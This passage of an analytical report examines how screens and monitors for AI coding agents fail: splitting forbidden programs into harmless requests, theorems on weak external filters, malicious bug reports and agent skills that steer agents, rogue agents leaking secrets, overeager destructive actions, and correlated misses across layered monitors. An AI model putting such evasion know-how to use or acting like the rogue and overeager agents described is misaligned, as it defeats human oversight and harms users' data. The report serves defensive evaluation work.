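The same paper also argues that a screen can fail even when no text is disguised. A program's function depends on its parts and on how they fit together. If a screen checks each part in a separate conversation, and each part has ordinary uses, it can approve all of them without ever seeing the whole program.

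In a harmless example, a university could tell a coding assistant not to solve a homework exercise that asks students to write a program that plays noughts and crosses. In separate conversations, a student asks for a function that draws a grid, one that reads a move from the keyboard and one that checks whether three cells match. Each is a reasonable request for a beginner to make. The student then combines the answers and hands in the game. A more accurate screen would not have prevented this, because it was correct to allow each request on its own.

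The student still had to know which parts the game needs and how to connect them. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this requirement can make the method useless. Letting a model output single letters doesn't reveal a secret, because a user who can put the letters in the right order already knows it. The method is most useful to someone who knows the design and wants to save labour, and less useful to a beginner unless the model also explains the design.

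A provider can weaken the argument by judging an account's requests together, but a user can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Later sections cover tests of requests spread over several turns and how criminals split tasks.

Agents make screening harder because their software can combine permitted outputs. Glukhov and colleagues mention tools that might produce a forbidden action this way. Franco and Gershenson argue more generally that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe as a group. Approving each agent or command is therefore not enough to establish that what they do together is safe.

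### When the model has more computing power than the screen

The arguments so far would apply even to a screen with unlimited time, but providers want screens that use much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies what a model can hide from such a screen. Its main theorem is about instruction screens and has three premises.

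- The screen runs significantly faster than the model. Its builders can query the model while training the screen, but the screen has no full access to the model's internals when in use.
- Innocent requests are varied enough that there are many of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

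The conclusion is that for any such source of innocent requests, there is a model and a source of harmful requests for which no such screen can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. This assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which has not been proved, though cryptographers have several candidate designs. The gap in computing power matters because the model has time to solve a puzzle that the screen does not have time to solve.

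The theorem proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they still conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety, and they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real thefts. That history is a reason to take the result seriously, but neither it nor the theorem shows that any model on the market has this weakness. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that an external screen that uses little compute will work for every possible model.

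The main theorem does not apply to a screen as powerful as the model, because such a screen could do any computation that the model does. Ball and colleagues object that the provider could then use the screen in place of the model, and that somebody would still have to make sure the screen was trustworthy. This objection is strongest when the provider distrusts its own model. If the main worry is a malicious user, a second copy of the same model with different instructions may be a sensible judge, though running it takes a lot of compute. The theorem also does not apply to the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, which takes little compute but reads the model's internals.

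Ball and colleagues show that even much stronger instruction screens can fail if the model cooperates with a malicious user, for instance through a shared secret key. The proof needs weaker cryptographic assumptions. They also prove that for every model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient screen can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the screen runs for longer than the model.

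The result about output screens depends on harm being hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that an output screen is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A script that openly erases a customer database is much closer to that easy case than a large program with one deliberate weakness.

### Facts that are not in the text

Suppose two people send a coding agent the same request: "Copy the photos in this folder to my external drive, then delete the originals." One owns the photos and needs the space. The other has borrowed a flatmate's laptop and is taking the photos without permission. The agent writes the same script for both, though running it may be a crime in the second case.

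These two requests have identical text, so a screen that receives only the text must give them the same verdict. The correct verdicts differ, so the screen must be wrong about one of them. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the missing fact is about the people and the photos.

For texts like this one, the screen's recall always equals its false-positive rate. If 2 of every 100 people who send the request lack permission, blocking everyone catches those 2 and wrongly blocks the other 98. Blocking a random half of the requests catches, on average, 1 of the 2 and wrongly blocks 49 of the 98.

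Writers on computer viruses met the same difficulty. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes a program that asks the user's permission and then copies itself into other programs to compress them and save disk space. It is a virus under Cohen's definition, but a useful one. Evans describes a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware or an ad blocker that the computer's owner chose to install. Franco and Gershenson observe that Alice may consider a program safe if it harms Bob but not her. They therefore leave "dangerous" undefined and begin their mathematics by assuming that someone has already identified a dangerous program.

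If a request announces a theft, however, its text does distinguish the thief from the owner. In other cases, outside information such as Anthropic's user verification can help, but it has to be harder to fake than the statement "these are my photos", which a borrower can easily add to the request.

### Protection that does not depend on reading intent

Cohen concluded in 1987 that the only provably safe policy against viruses was isolation, in which systems share nothing. He also considered it unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work. Partial isolation suits coding agents well. If an agent works on a copy of the project, on a machine with no network connection, a destructive command can damage only the copy, whether it came from a malicious user, a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake. But this sandbox protects other systems only while the code stays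 inside it, and a user who asks for ransomware can copy the finished code out and run it elsewhere.

Permissions work in a similar way. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating screening as a security problem and using access controls, which limit what untrusted users and inputs can reach. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. Such a monitor could block every deletion outside the project folder without predicting anything about the program. It could not perfectly enforce a rule against saving malicious code to a file, because it would have to judge what the code does. Permissions also would not settle the case of the photos, because the borrower has the owner's access.

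Another option is to accept only programs that are easy to check. Pérez-Acle's example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. This works if the programs people need are among those it can check. That condition is much harder to meet for a general coding assistant, because its users may need almost any kind of program.

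An imperfect screen can still make attacks take more effort. Cohen suggested in 1984 that a detector that misses some viruses and flags some legitimate programs might still slow a virus without disturbing legitimate work much. If a screen catches 95% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one through. If the provider closes the account after three blocks, the attacker has about a 14% chance of getting a request through before the account is closed. These figures are probably too favourable to the defender, because attackers can learn from each block, open new accounts and share whatever works.

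## Detection rates on fixed test sets

On fixed test sets, language models have flagged between about a third and all of the malicious items. Some screens are better than others, but the results also depend on what the testers counted as malicious, which harmless items they included, and how many of each kind they used.

### Requests

Testing an instruction screen requires a set of requests labeled malicious or harmless, and the right label often depends on a policy choice. For example, the collections merged into the validated prompt bank did not always separate requests for malicious code from questions about security.

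Suppose 100 prompts in a test set are labeled malicious, but 20 of them only ask how some kind of malware works. One screen blocks all 100. Another blocks the 80 requests for code and lets the model answer the 20 questions. Measured against the labels, the first screen has a recall of 100% and the second has 80%. But if the provider's policy allows such questions, the second screen made no mistakes and the first wrongly blocked 20 acceptable questions.

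Having several people vote on each label would remove careless errors but wouldn't settle which policy a provider should have. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did better in strict mode on one public test and in loose mode on another, as one would expect if the two tests' labellers applied different standards.

A screen that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a collection that contains only malicious prompts. To find out whether a screen can tell harmless prompts from malicious ones, testers also need harmless prompts that resemble malicious ones, such as a request for a backup tool that encrypts its owner's files.

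### Packages

Labellers have more evidence when judging code than when judging instructions, because they can inspect what the code does. Several tests of code screens use packages, which are bundles of code that programmers download and build into their own software. Attackers publish malicious packages in public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. These tests measure how well a model recognises malware that attackers have already released, which may look different from code that a model writes on request.

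Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024) reported an early test in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*. They ran GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5, both from late 2023, on 2,180 npm packages with known malicious code and 2,935 without. Each model wrote reports on each file, criticised them, then produced a final report with a malware score between 0 and 1.

GPT-4 reached 99% precision and an F1 score of 97%, while GPT-3.5 reached 91% and 94%. These figures imply a recall of about 95% for GPT-4 and 97% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 therefore missed slightly more malicious code, but it raised fewer false alarms. If the scores count packages, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones and GPT-3.5 about 7%. The language models also beat 39 custom rules for CodeQL, a static analysis tool, by 16% in precision and 9% in F1 score. Using those rules to choose which files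 GPT-4 read cut its costs by 76%.

These are good results for three-year-old models, but the test was probably easier than live screening. An automated tool had flagged every malicious package in the collection before researchers confirmed it by hand. Malware that no tool had flagged was therefore missing from the malicious group, and some may have been in the harmless one. The team also left out very large packages to save money. Several of the authors worked at Socket, a company that uses the same method on about 17 million package versions each quarter. At that volume, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 170,000 false alarms per quarter.

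Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, found a much wider spread. They collected 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages from PyPI. Running every model on all of them would have cost too much, so they based the package verdicts on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. They tested thirteen models on these files, using five prompting methods and up to three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The average F1 score ranged from 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to 0.99 for GPT-4.1.

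Most of the errors were false alarms. Recall fell below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, but precision fell below 50% in 51% of them. A model that catches all 10 malicious files at 50% precision also flags 10 of the 93 harmless ones. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI holds about 73 harmless packages for each malicious one. At that ratio, the same model's precision would be about 11%.

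GPT-4.1 made no errors in eight of its ten combinations, and its score of 0.95 in each of the other two corresponds to a single mistake. This is limited evidence of a low miss rate, because there were only ten malicious files to catch. A screen that misses a quarter of such files on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The study collected 19,570 verdicts by running the same 103 files repeatedly, which adds no new packages to the evidence.

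The harmless packages were also unusually short. The team kept the shortest 3,700 that had at least 20 lines of code, and none had more than 260 lines. The median package in the collection they came from had 288 lines.

### What the models misread in packages

Ryan and colleagues gave the models a second task that reveals more about why they go wrong. The models had to pick out the malicious features of each of the 370 malicious packages from a list of 47. In 92% of the responses at least one feature was right, but only 0.3% of the responses matched the labels exactly.

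The models commonly mistook ordinary functions for attacks. Many legitimate programs download files, write to disk or include an installation script, as malware does. When a script downloaded a harmless program, the models often reported a "payload dropper", code that fetches malware. They wrongly reported an attack at installation more than 12,000 times in about 51,000 responses. All the packages in this task were malicious, so these errors don't directly explain the false alarms on harmless files. But a model that mistakes a routine download for an attack in a malicious package will probably do so in a harmless one.

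The models also missed features that depend on facts outside the code. They missed 75% of typosquatting cases, where an attacker gives a package a near-misspelling of a popular package's name, and 97% of combosquatting cases, where the attacker adds a word to a popular name. Recognising either requires knowing which packages are popular. By contrast, the models missed only 29% of the shell commands, which are visible in the code. They also missed 88% of decoy functions, which make a package look useful. A decoy can work exactly as documented, so recognising it requires judging why the author included it.

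Some of the errors were in the labels. In one package, the labels listed a reverse shell, code that gives an outsider control of a machine, but the package's author had disabled that line, so it could never run. The model instead reported a shell command that did run. Ryan and colleagues judged the model's answer better than the label, but the scoring counted it as wrong.

### Agent skills

A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can load to learn a new task. A screen for skills therefore has to judge both prose and code. ClawHub, the marketplace for the open agent platform OpenClaw, holds more than 60,000 skills, and anyone can publish there. In one campaign, attackers added 1,184 malicious skills despite the marketplace's checks.

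Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, compared screens on 78 ClawHub skills that they treat as confirmed malicious and 22 that they treat as benign. Their own screen, SkillVetBench, uses an LLM judge that rates five kinds of risk from 0 to 3 and combines them into a score out of 10:

risk score = (2R + 1.5D + 1.5U + 2S + 2C) ÷ 2.7

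Here R is how easily outside text can redirect the skill, D is how sensitive its data is, U is how hard its actions are to undo, S is how far the damage could spread, and C is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others. A skill that scores 4 or more counts as suspicious. The judge flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 benign ones.

A general language model given no examples did much worse. *SkillVetBench*, a companion paper by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), reports a miss rate of 26%, but according to the underlying counts, this covers only the 27 command-injection skills, of which the model missed 7. Across all 69 malicious skills for which it has results, the model missed 23, or 33%, and it wrongly flagged 3 of the 22 benign ones. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, caught only 15 of the 78 malicious skills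 and none of the 19 prompt-injection skills. Antivirus engines look for known patterns in code, and the danger in prompt-injection skills lies in the written instructions.

The perfect score has a simple statistical limit. If a screen's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n harmless items is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true false-positive rate were 13%, the chance of seeing zero errors in 22 items would be about 5%. Zero errors in 22 is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 13%. Hossain and colleagues use a slightly different method and get an upper limit of about 15%. By the first method, the result on the 78 malicious skills is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 4%.

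The range of possible false positive rates matters a great deal in a marketplace because few of the skills are malicious. The 1,184 skills from the attack campaign would make up about 2% of a marketplace with 60,000 skills. At that base rate, a screen with perfect recall would have a precision of 100% if it flagged no harmless skills but about 14% if it flagged 13% of them, and the test results are consistent with both rates.

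The choice of benign skills also made the test easier. Hossain and colleagues count a skill as benign if it shows none of the warning signs in their seven categories, which include running shell commands and installing software without checking it. The judge looks for much the same signs. Many useful skills run shell commands, and the harmless ones among them would be the hardest cases for this judge, but the definition excludes them from the benign group.

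The malicious labels have a related problem. The skills originally came with the marketplace's ratings of malicious, suspicious or benign, and several of the seven categories describe carelessness as well as intent. A skill that installs software without checking it, for example, may be insecure rather than malicious. The team ran ten selected skills in a sandbox and found firm evidence of harmful behaviour in six. The other 72 were rated suspicious, which the headline result counts as detection. An operator who blocked only skills rated malicious would stop 6 of the 78.

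Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Both papers report no false positives, which would make precision 1, but the companion paper lists it as 0.96. The team also tested four models as the judge, and the share of skills flagged ranged from 35% for Mixtral-8x7B to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. The Qwen judge must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign skills if the 95% is a share of all 100 skills, or missed about four malicious skills if it is a share of the 78 malicious ones. Neither is a perfect score, so the perfect score reported must depend on a particular choice of model or settings.

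A correct verdict helps only if something acts on it. In one sandbox test, an agent used a skill presented as an update checker. Two scanners had marked the skill as suspicious, but the agent never received the warning. It made at least 22 tool calls and tried to install an unrelated trading program, but failed because it lacked administrator rights.

### Step-by-step monitoring of agents

A screen can read a skill as a whole because it is a finished text, but an execution gate has to judge an agent's actions one at a time. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that work like execution gates. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write records of coding agents that either completed their task properly or went rogue at a known step, for example by copying secrets to an outside server. The main test used 108 rogue and 108 clean runs. A monitor read each proposed step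 before it took effect, and only the monitor's first alarm in each run counted.

An LLM judge built on GPT-4.1-mini performed best, flagging 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. A set of 847 fixed text patterns flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs but also 77.8% of the clean ones. A third monitor applied the patterns first and sent only uncertain steps to the judge. It flagged 75.9% of the rogue runs and 44.4% of the clean ones, so it was worse than the judge alone on both measures. The judge had no chance to correct mistakes in steps that the patterns had already classified as harmless or rogue.

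Felicia and colleagues calculate precision for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in a larger collection they had put together. At that rate, about 60% of the judge's alarms would be correct, compared with 9% for the patterns. They chose this base rate, and real agents may misbehave far less often. If one run in a hundred were rogue, the judge's precision would fall to about 15%.

Recall also doesn't measure when an alarm came. On average, the patterns raised their first alarm five steps before the agent went wrong, so much of their 86% recall comes from false alarms in runs that happened to go bad later. Felicia and colleagues therefore measured the share of flagged runs in which the alarm came at the first rogue step or within three steps after it. This share was 89% for the judge and 23% for the patterns, which is about what alarms at random steps would produce. Of all rogue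 runs, the judge raised a timely alarm in 85% and the patterns in about 20%.

The same judge did much worse on a larger set of 639 rogue and 639 clean runs, where its recall was about 62% and its false-positive rate was 36.4%. At those rates, its precision at the 8.1% base rate would be 13% instead of 60%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because they had used the scenarios behind the larger one to develop their patterns. They also say that the clean runs in the larger set were artificially hard for the judge. That could explain the extra false alarms, but not why the judge missed 38% of the rogue runs instead of 5%. The 95.4% recall on the smaller set may therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the team held back.

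### Auto mode, stage by stage

Models wrote all the runs in StepShield. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode partly on records of real work. One test set contains 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. Another contains 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused at the time or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third contains 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many disguised. The results are for the gate at launch, before it moved to Claude Sonnet 5.

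| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage released about 810 (95%) of the 850 harmless calls that the first stage had blocked. It also released 39 of the 982 data leaks that the first stage had caught, and about one in nine of the overeager actions.

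This may be a good trade for a tool that people use all day. If one call in a thousand is overeager, about 17% of blocks would be correct with both stages, but only about 1% with the first stage alone. Users who see that many false alarms might well switch the gate off, and then it would catch nothing.

The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to real use, but also the least certain. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what the gate should read, so they aren't a fully independent test. The set also includes only actions that a person noticed. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, so some overeager actions probably went through without anyone objecting. If those were the subtler ones, the real miss rate could be higher.

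Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the gate had detected the danger, such as an agent about to delete something or overwrite a project's history, but had wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. One user had written "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes to the code, and the gate treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, the gate treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

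A screen that is better at recognizing dangerous commands would not fix this, because the existing one already recognized these commands as dangerous. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and arguably a step back for those who read every request carefully.

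### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Screen | Malicious items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahan and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 5% of 2,180 packages | about 1% of 2,935 |
| Ryan and colleagues | GPT-4.1, in most settings | none of 10 files | none of 93 |
| Hossain and colleagues | General model without examples | 33% of 69 skills | 14% of 22 |
| Hossain and colleagues | SkillVetBench judge | none of 78 skills | none of 22 |
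| Felicia and colleagues, main test | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.6% of 108 runs | 5.6% of 108 |
| Felicia and colleagues, larger set | GPT-4.1-mini | about 38% of 639 runs | 36.4% of 639 |
| Anthropic, real actions | Both stages of auto mode | 17% of 52 actions | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
| Anthropic, synthetic leaks | Both stages of auto mode | 5.7% of 1,000 leaks | 0.4% of the same 10,000 calls |

The false-alarm rates differ partly because they are measured per call in one case and per run in the other. Anthropic's 0.4% is per call, whereas StepShield's 5.6% is per run, and a run has about a dozen steps. If errors at each step are independent, 5.6% per run is about 0.5% per step. The two screens then look almost equally prone to false alarms, although the published figures differ by a factor of 14.

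The harmless items also vary in difficulty. Most everyday calls look nothing like an attack, whereas StepShield pairs each rogue run with a clean run on the same task, so the task alone doesn't reveal which run is rogue. A provider could report one false-positive rate for ordinary traffic and another for harmless items that resemble attacks.

Results on the same test items still depend heavily on the model and the prompt. In StepShield's main test, OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 0.9% of the clean runs and had a recall of 88%, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.6% and had a recall of 95%. Claude Opus 4 had the same false-positive rate as GPT-4.1-mini and a recall of 93%, at 50 times the cost. On the larger set, asking only whether a step was safe gave a recall of 52%. Adding categories and examples to the prompt raised this to 62%, and also asking for written reasoning raised it to 64%.

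Adding examples to the prompt doesn't always help, though. In Ryan and colleagues' test, the average F1 score across models was 0.74 without examples and 0.23 with them. Flagging every file would have scored 0.18, so most models given examples did little better than that. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with a perfect score either way. When the team used a method that takes a vote over several answers, changing only the temperature raised one version of Qwen-3's score from 0 to 1. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact model, prompt and settings used.

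Finally, the tests differ in how many of their cases depend on facts that the screen doesn't receive. Those facts are sometimes easy to supply. For example, Ryan and colleagues recommend checking package names against a popularity index and authors against a reputation service.

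## Why checking both instruction and code adds less than expected

When researchers ran an instruction screen and a code screen on the same attacks, the instruction screen caught 47%, the code screen caught 59%, and the pair caught only 69%. The pair could in principle have caught every attack, but both screens caught many of the same ones.

### The overlap formula

For two screens, A and B, that check the same set of attacks:

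combined coverage = recall of A + recall of B − overlap

Combined coverage is the share of attacks that at least one screen catches. It equals the sum of the two screens' recalls minus the overlap, which is the share that both catch, because the sum counts the overlap twice. If screen A catches 60 of 100 attacks and screen B catches 50, with 40 caught by both, together they catch 60 + 50 − 40 = 70.

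With these two recalls, the pair could catch anywhere from 60 attacks, if B caught only attacks that A also caught, to all 100, if B caught all 40 that A missed. A buyer therefore can't work out from separately published rates how many attacks two products catch together. Someone has to run both products on the same attacks and count how many at least one of them catches.

A useful benchmark is the result for independent screens. Two screens are independent if knowing that one caught an attack tells you nothing about whether the other did. In that case:

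combined coverage = 1 − (miss rate of A × miss rate of B)

In the example, this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, so the pair falls ten percentage points short. Anyone who multiplies two miss rates to estimate the remaining risk is assuming that the two screens' misses are independent. Screens that cover each other's gaps can do better than independent ones.

### Malicious bug reports

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito ran both kinds of screen on the same attacks. They studied automated program repair, in which an agent reads a bug report and writes a patch (a set of code changes) to fix the bug. Anyone can file a report with an open-source project, so the agent's instruction may come from an attacker. They used a language model to write 51 malicious reports for five well-known Python projects and gave them to a repair agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The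 agent wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

The best instruction screen was o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, with a short prompt asking whether the report was suspicious. It caught 24 of the 51 reports. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, then reviewed the patches and raised a security concern about 30 of them. At least one of the two caught 35, so both caught the same 19 (24 + 30 − 35).

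Independent screens with the same recalls would have caught about 40, with an overlap of about 14. An overlap of 19 or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The same calculation for each type of attack shows where most of the shortfall comes from.

| What the report tried to achieve | Reports | o4-mini | Copilot review | At least one | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
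| Add irrelevant material | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert insecure code | 14 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12.3 |
| Leak secrets from, or run code on, the test servers | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10.6 |
| Waste effort on a realistic but pointless change | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Total | 51 | 24 | 30 | 35 | 36.4 |

If the screens were independent within each type, they would catch about 36 reports, only one more than they did, and that gap could easily be due to chance. About 3.5 of the 4.9 missing catches therefore come from differences between the types. Both screens readily caught the attacks on the test servers, and neither caught any of the requests for irrelevant material, so their successes and failures tend to coincide when all the reports are pooled.

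The combined rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. It would have been higher with more attacks on the test servers and lower with more attempts to undo security fixes. Some misses also matter less than others. Of the 16 reports that both screens missed, nine only wasted time and computing power. The two screens together caught 31 (82%) of the 38 reports that aimed to weaken security or attack the test servers.

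Adding more instruction screens helped little. According to Przymus and colleagues, o4-mini caught every report that GPT-4.1-mini, another small OpenAI model, caught. The guard models, which included versions of Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, each caught between zero and five reports. All the instruction screens together caught 32, eight more than o4-mini alone. But with Copilot's review included, the extra screens raised the total only from 35 to 37, because Copilot also caught six of those eight.

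The count of 30 catches for Copilot is also generous. The researchers counted a patch as caught if any comment contained a security hint, but somebody would still have to read the comment and decide whether to reject the patch. Copilot hides its low-confidence comments until the reader opens them, and it displayed a security comment without that step on only 15 or 16 of the patches. A reviewer in a hurry might therefore have stopped far fewer than 30.

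The paper's text and table differ on some counts, and the calculations here use the table. According to the text, patch review added nine catches to the instruction screen's 24, which would make 33, but the table and the stated total give 35. With structured output, where the model fills in fixed fields, GPT-4.1-mini has 12 catches in the text and 10 in the table. Those 10 include all the attacks on the test servers, but o4-mini with plain-text output caught only eight of these attacks. The claim that o4-mini caught everything GPT-4.1-mini did can therefore be true only when both use the same output format.

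### Three tools reading the same code

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) combined different kinds of screen on one text in *Hidden in the Comments*, whereas the bug-report test combined screens of two different texts. They gave ten small open models unfinished web applications with comments calling for insecure code, like those an attacker might plant in a shared example. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity.

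The team then measured three code screens on the vulnerable completions. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for known insecure patterns, caught 21.4%. Taint analysis, which traces untrusted input through a program to places where it could do damage, caught 32.1%. An LLM judge caught 71.0%. Together, the three screens caught 78.4%, counting a completion as caught if any of them flagged it. They would have caught 84.5% if their detections had been independent.

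The two static tools added 7.4 percentage points to the judge's result, about half the gain expected if their detections were independent of the judge's. The static tools work quite differently from a language model, but all three analyze the same code, and an insecure database query that is easy for a pattern matcher to detect is probably easy for a language model to detect as well.

In this test, Munir and colleagues labelled a completion vulnerable if any of five detectors, including the three screens being tested, found a weakness of at least medium severity. A false alarm could therefore count as a correct catch, and a weakness that all five missed wouldn't appear in the results. When the team removed each screen from the labelling before scoring it, the judge's recall fell to 67.9% and the combined figure to 74.5%. If some weaknesses escaped all five detectors, including them would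 lower the combined coverage and widen its gap from the coverage expected if the screens were independent. The judge was Phi-3, a small model, so its recall is weak evidence of how well current large models would do.

### A person as the second screen

Many companies use a human reviewer as the second check. A study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) can be used to calculate how much that reviewer adds. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also submitted the commands to auto mode, the execution gate in Claude Code.

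| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89.0% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. Together they caught 943, or 89.6%. Combining them therefore raised coverage by about half a percentage point over auto mode alone and by 76 points over the testers alone.

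The gain was small only partly because the testers and auto mode tended to catch the same commands. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode had blocked but only 5.2% of those it had allowed. If the two had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses instead of six, but coverage would still have risen only to 90.5% because the testers caught so little overall. The testers' attention also faded, and the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

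Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the design may have put the testers at a disadvantage. They worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had little to lose and didn't know the project well. An engineer who knows that a certain server holds the only copy of the customer records could catch a command that a gate would pass as routine. The study therefore gives a good idea of how much a tired tester unfamiliar with the project adds, but a poorer idea of how much the project's owner would add.

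People may also be more useful as reviewers when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more carefully than one command in a long series.

### Why screens miss the same attacks

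Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the share of attacks that two screens both miss when they are not independent:

share both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two screens' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when the screens are independent and higher when they tend to miss the same attacks. In the bug-report test, ρ is about 0.39. In Anthropic's study it is only about 0.09, which confirms that low human recall was the main problem there.

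Correlation matters more as screens improve. Two independent screens that each miss 5% of attacks would both miss one attack in 400. With a correlation of 0.39, they would both miss about one in 48, so a company that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the share of attacks that get past both screens by a factor of more than eight.

One reason both screens miss the same attacks is that they rely on the same visible cues. A coding model writes its code from the request, so the code often repeats whatever made the request suspicious. If a report asks the agent to send secrets to an outside server, the patch contains an outside address, and both look suspicious. But a report that asks the agent to undo a security fix can read like an ordinary complaint about a bad update, and the patch may only delete a few lines, in which case neither looks suspicious.

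Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that some attacks are harder to stop than others. They tested seven safeguards around a small chat model. About 71% of the correlation between the weaker safeguards disappeared after they accounted for how readily the unprotected model complied with each harmful request. On a second model, which refused more readily, the figure was 34%. The breakdown of the bug reports by type also suggests that some attacks are harder to stop.

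Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Shared training data is a likely reason, though neither result proves it.

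Later work suggests the problem persists with current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using a second judge from another company may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

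Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this loss as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 items that asked how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. The most accurate single model did about as well as the majority vote.

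In Kohli's test, item difficulty explained only about 7% of the accuracy the panel lost, which seems to conflict with Alotaibi and Ahmed's finding. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, while Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by how a model behaved. An item can be easy for people and still mislead most models. None of these tests of general judges involved malicious code, so the exact correlations may not carry over to security screens.

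The third cause is missing context. In the earlier example of the copied photos, the owner and the thief send the same request and get the same script, so the code screen has no more evidence of intent than the instruction screen did.

### Different information rather than another opinion

A second screen adds most when it has evidence the first one lacked. Sometimes the code provides that evidence, as when the script for the log-file task deletes the originals too early. But if a user openly asks for ransomware, the code mostly confirms what the request already revealed.

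*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra evidence helps. The same language models judged 80 malicious and 60 harmless agent skills, and only the evidence they received varied. Some versions of the test added the findings of a static scan. Others included a record of what happened when an agent tried out the skill in a sandbox, including the commands it ran and those it skipped as unsafe.

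| Evidence | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
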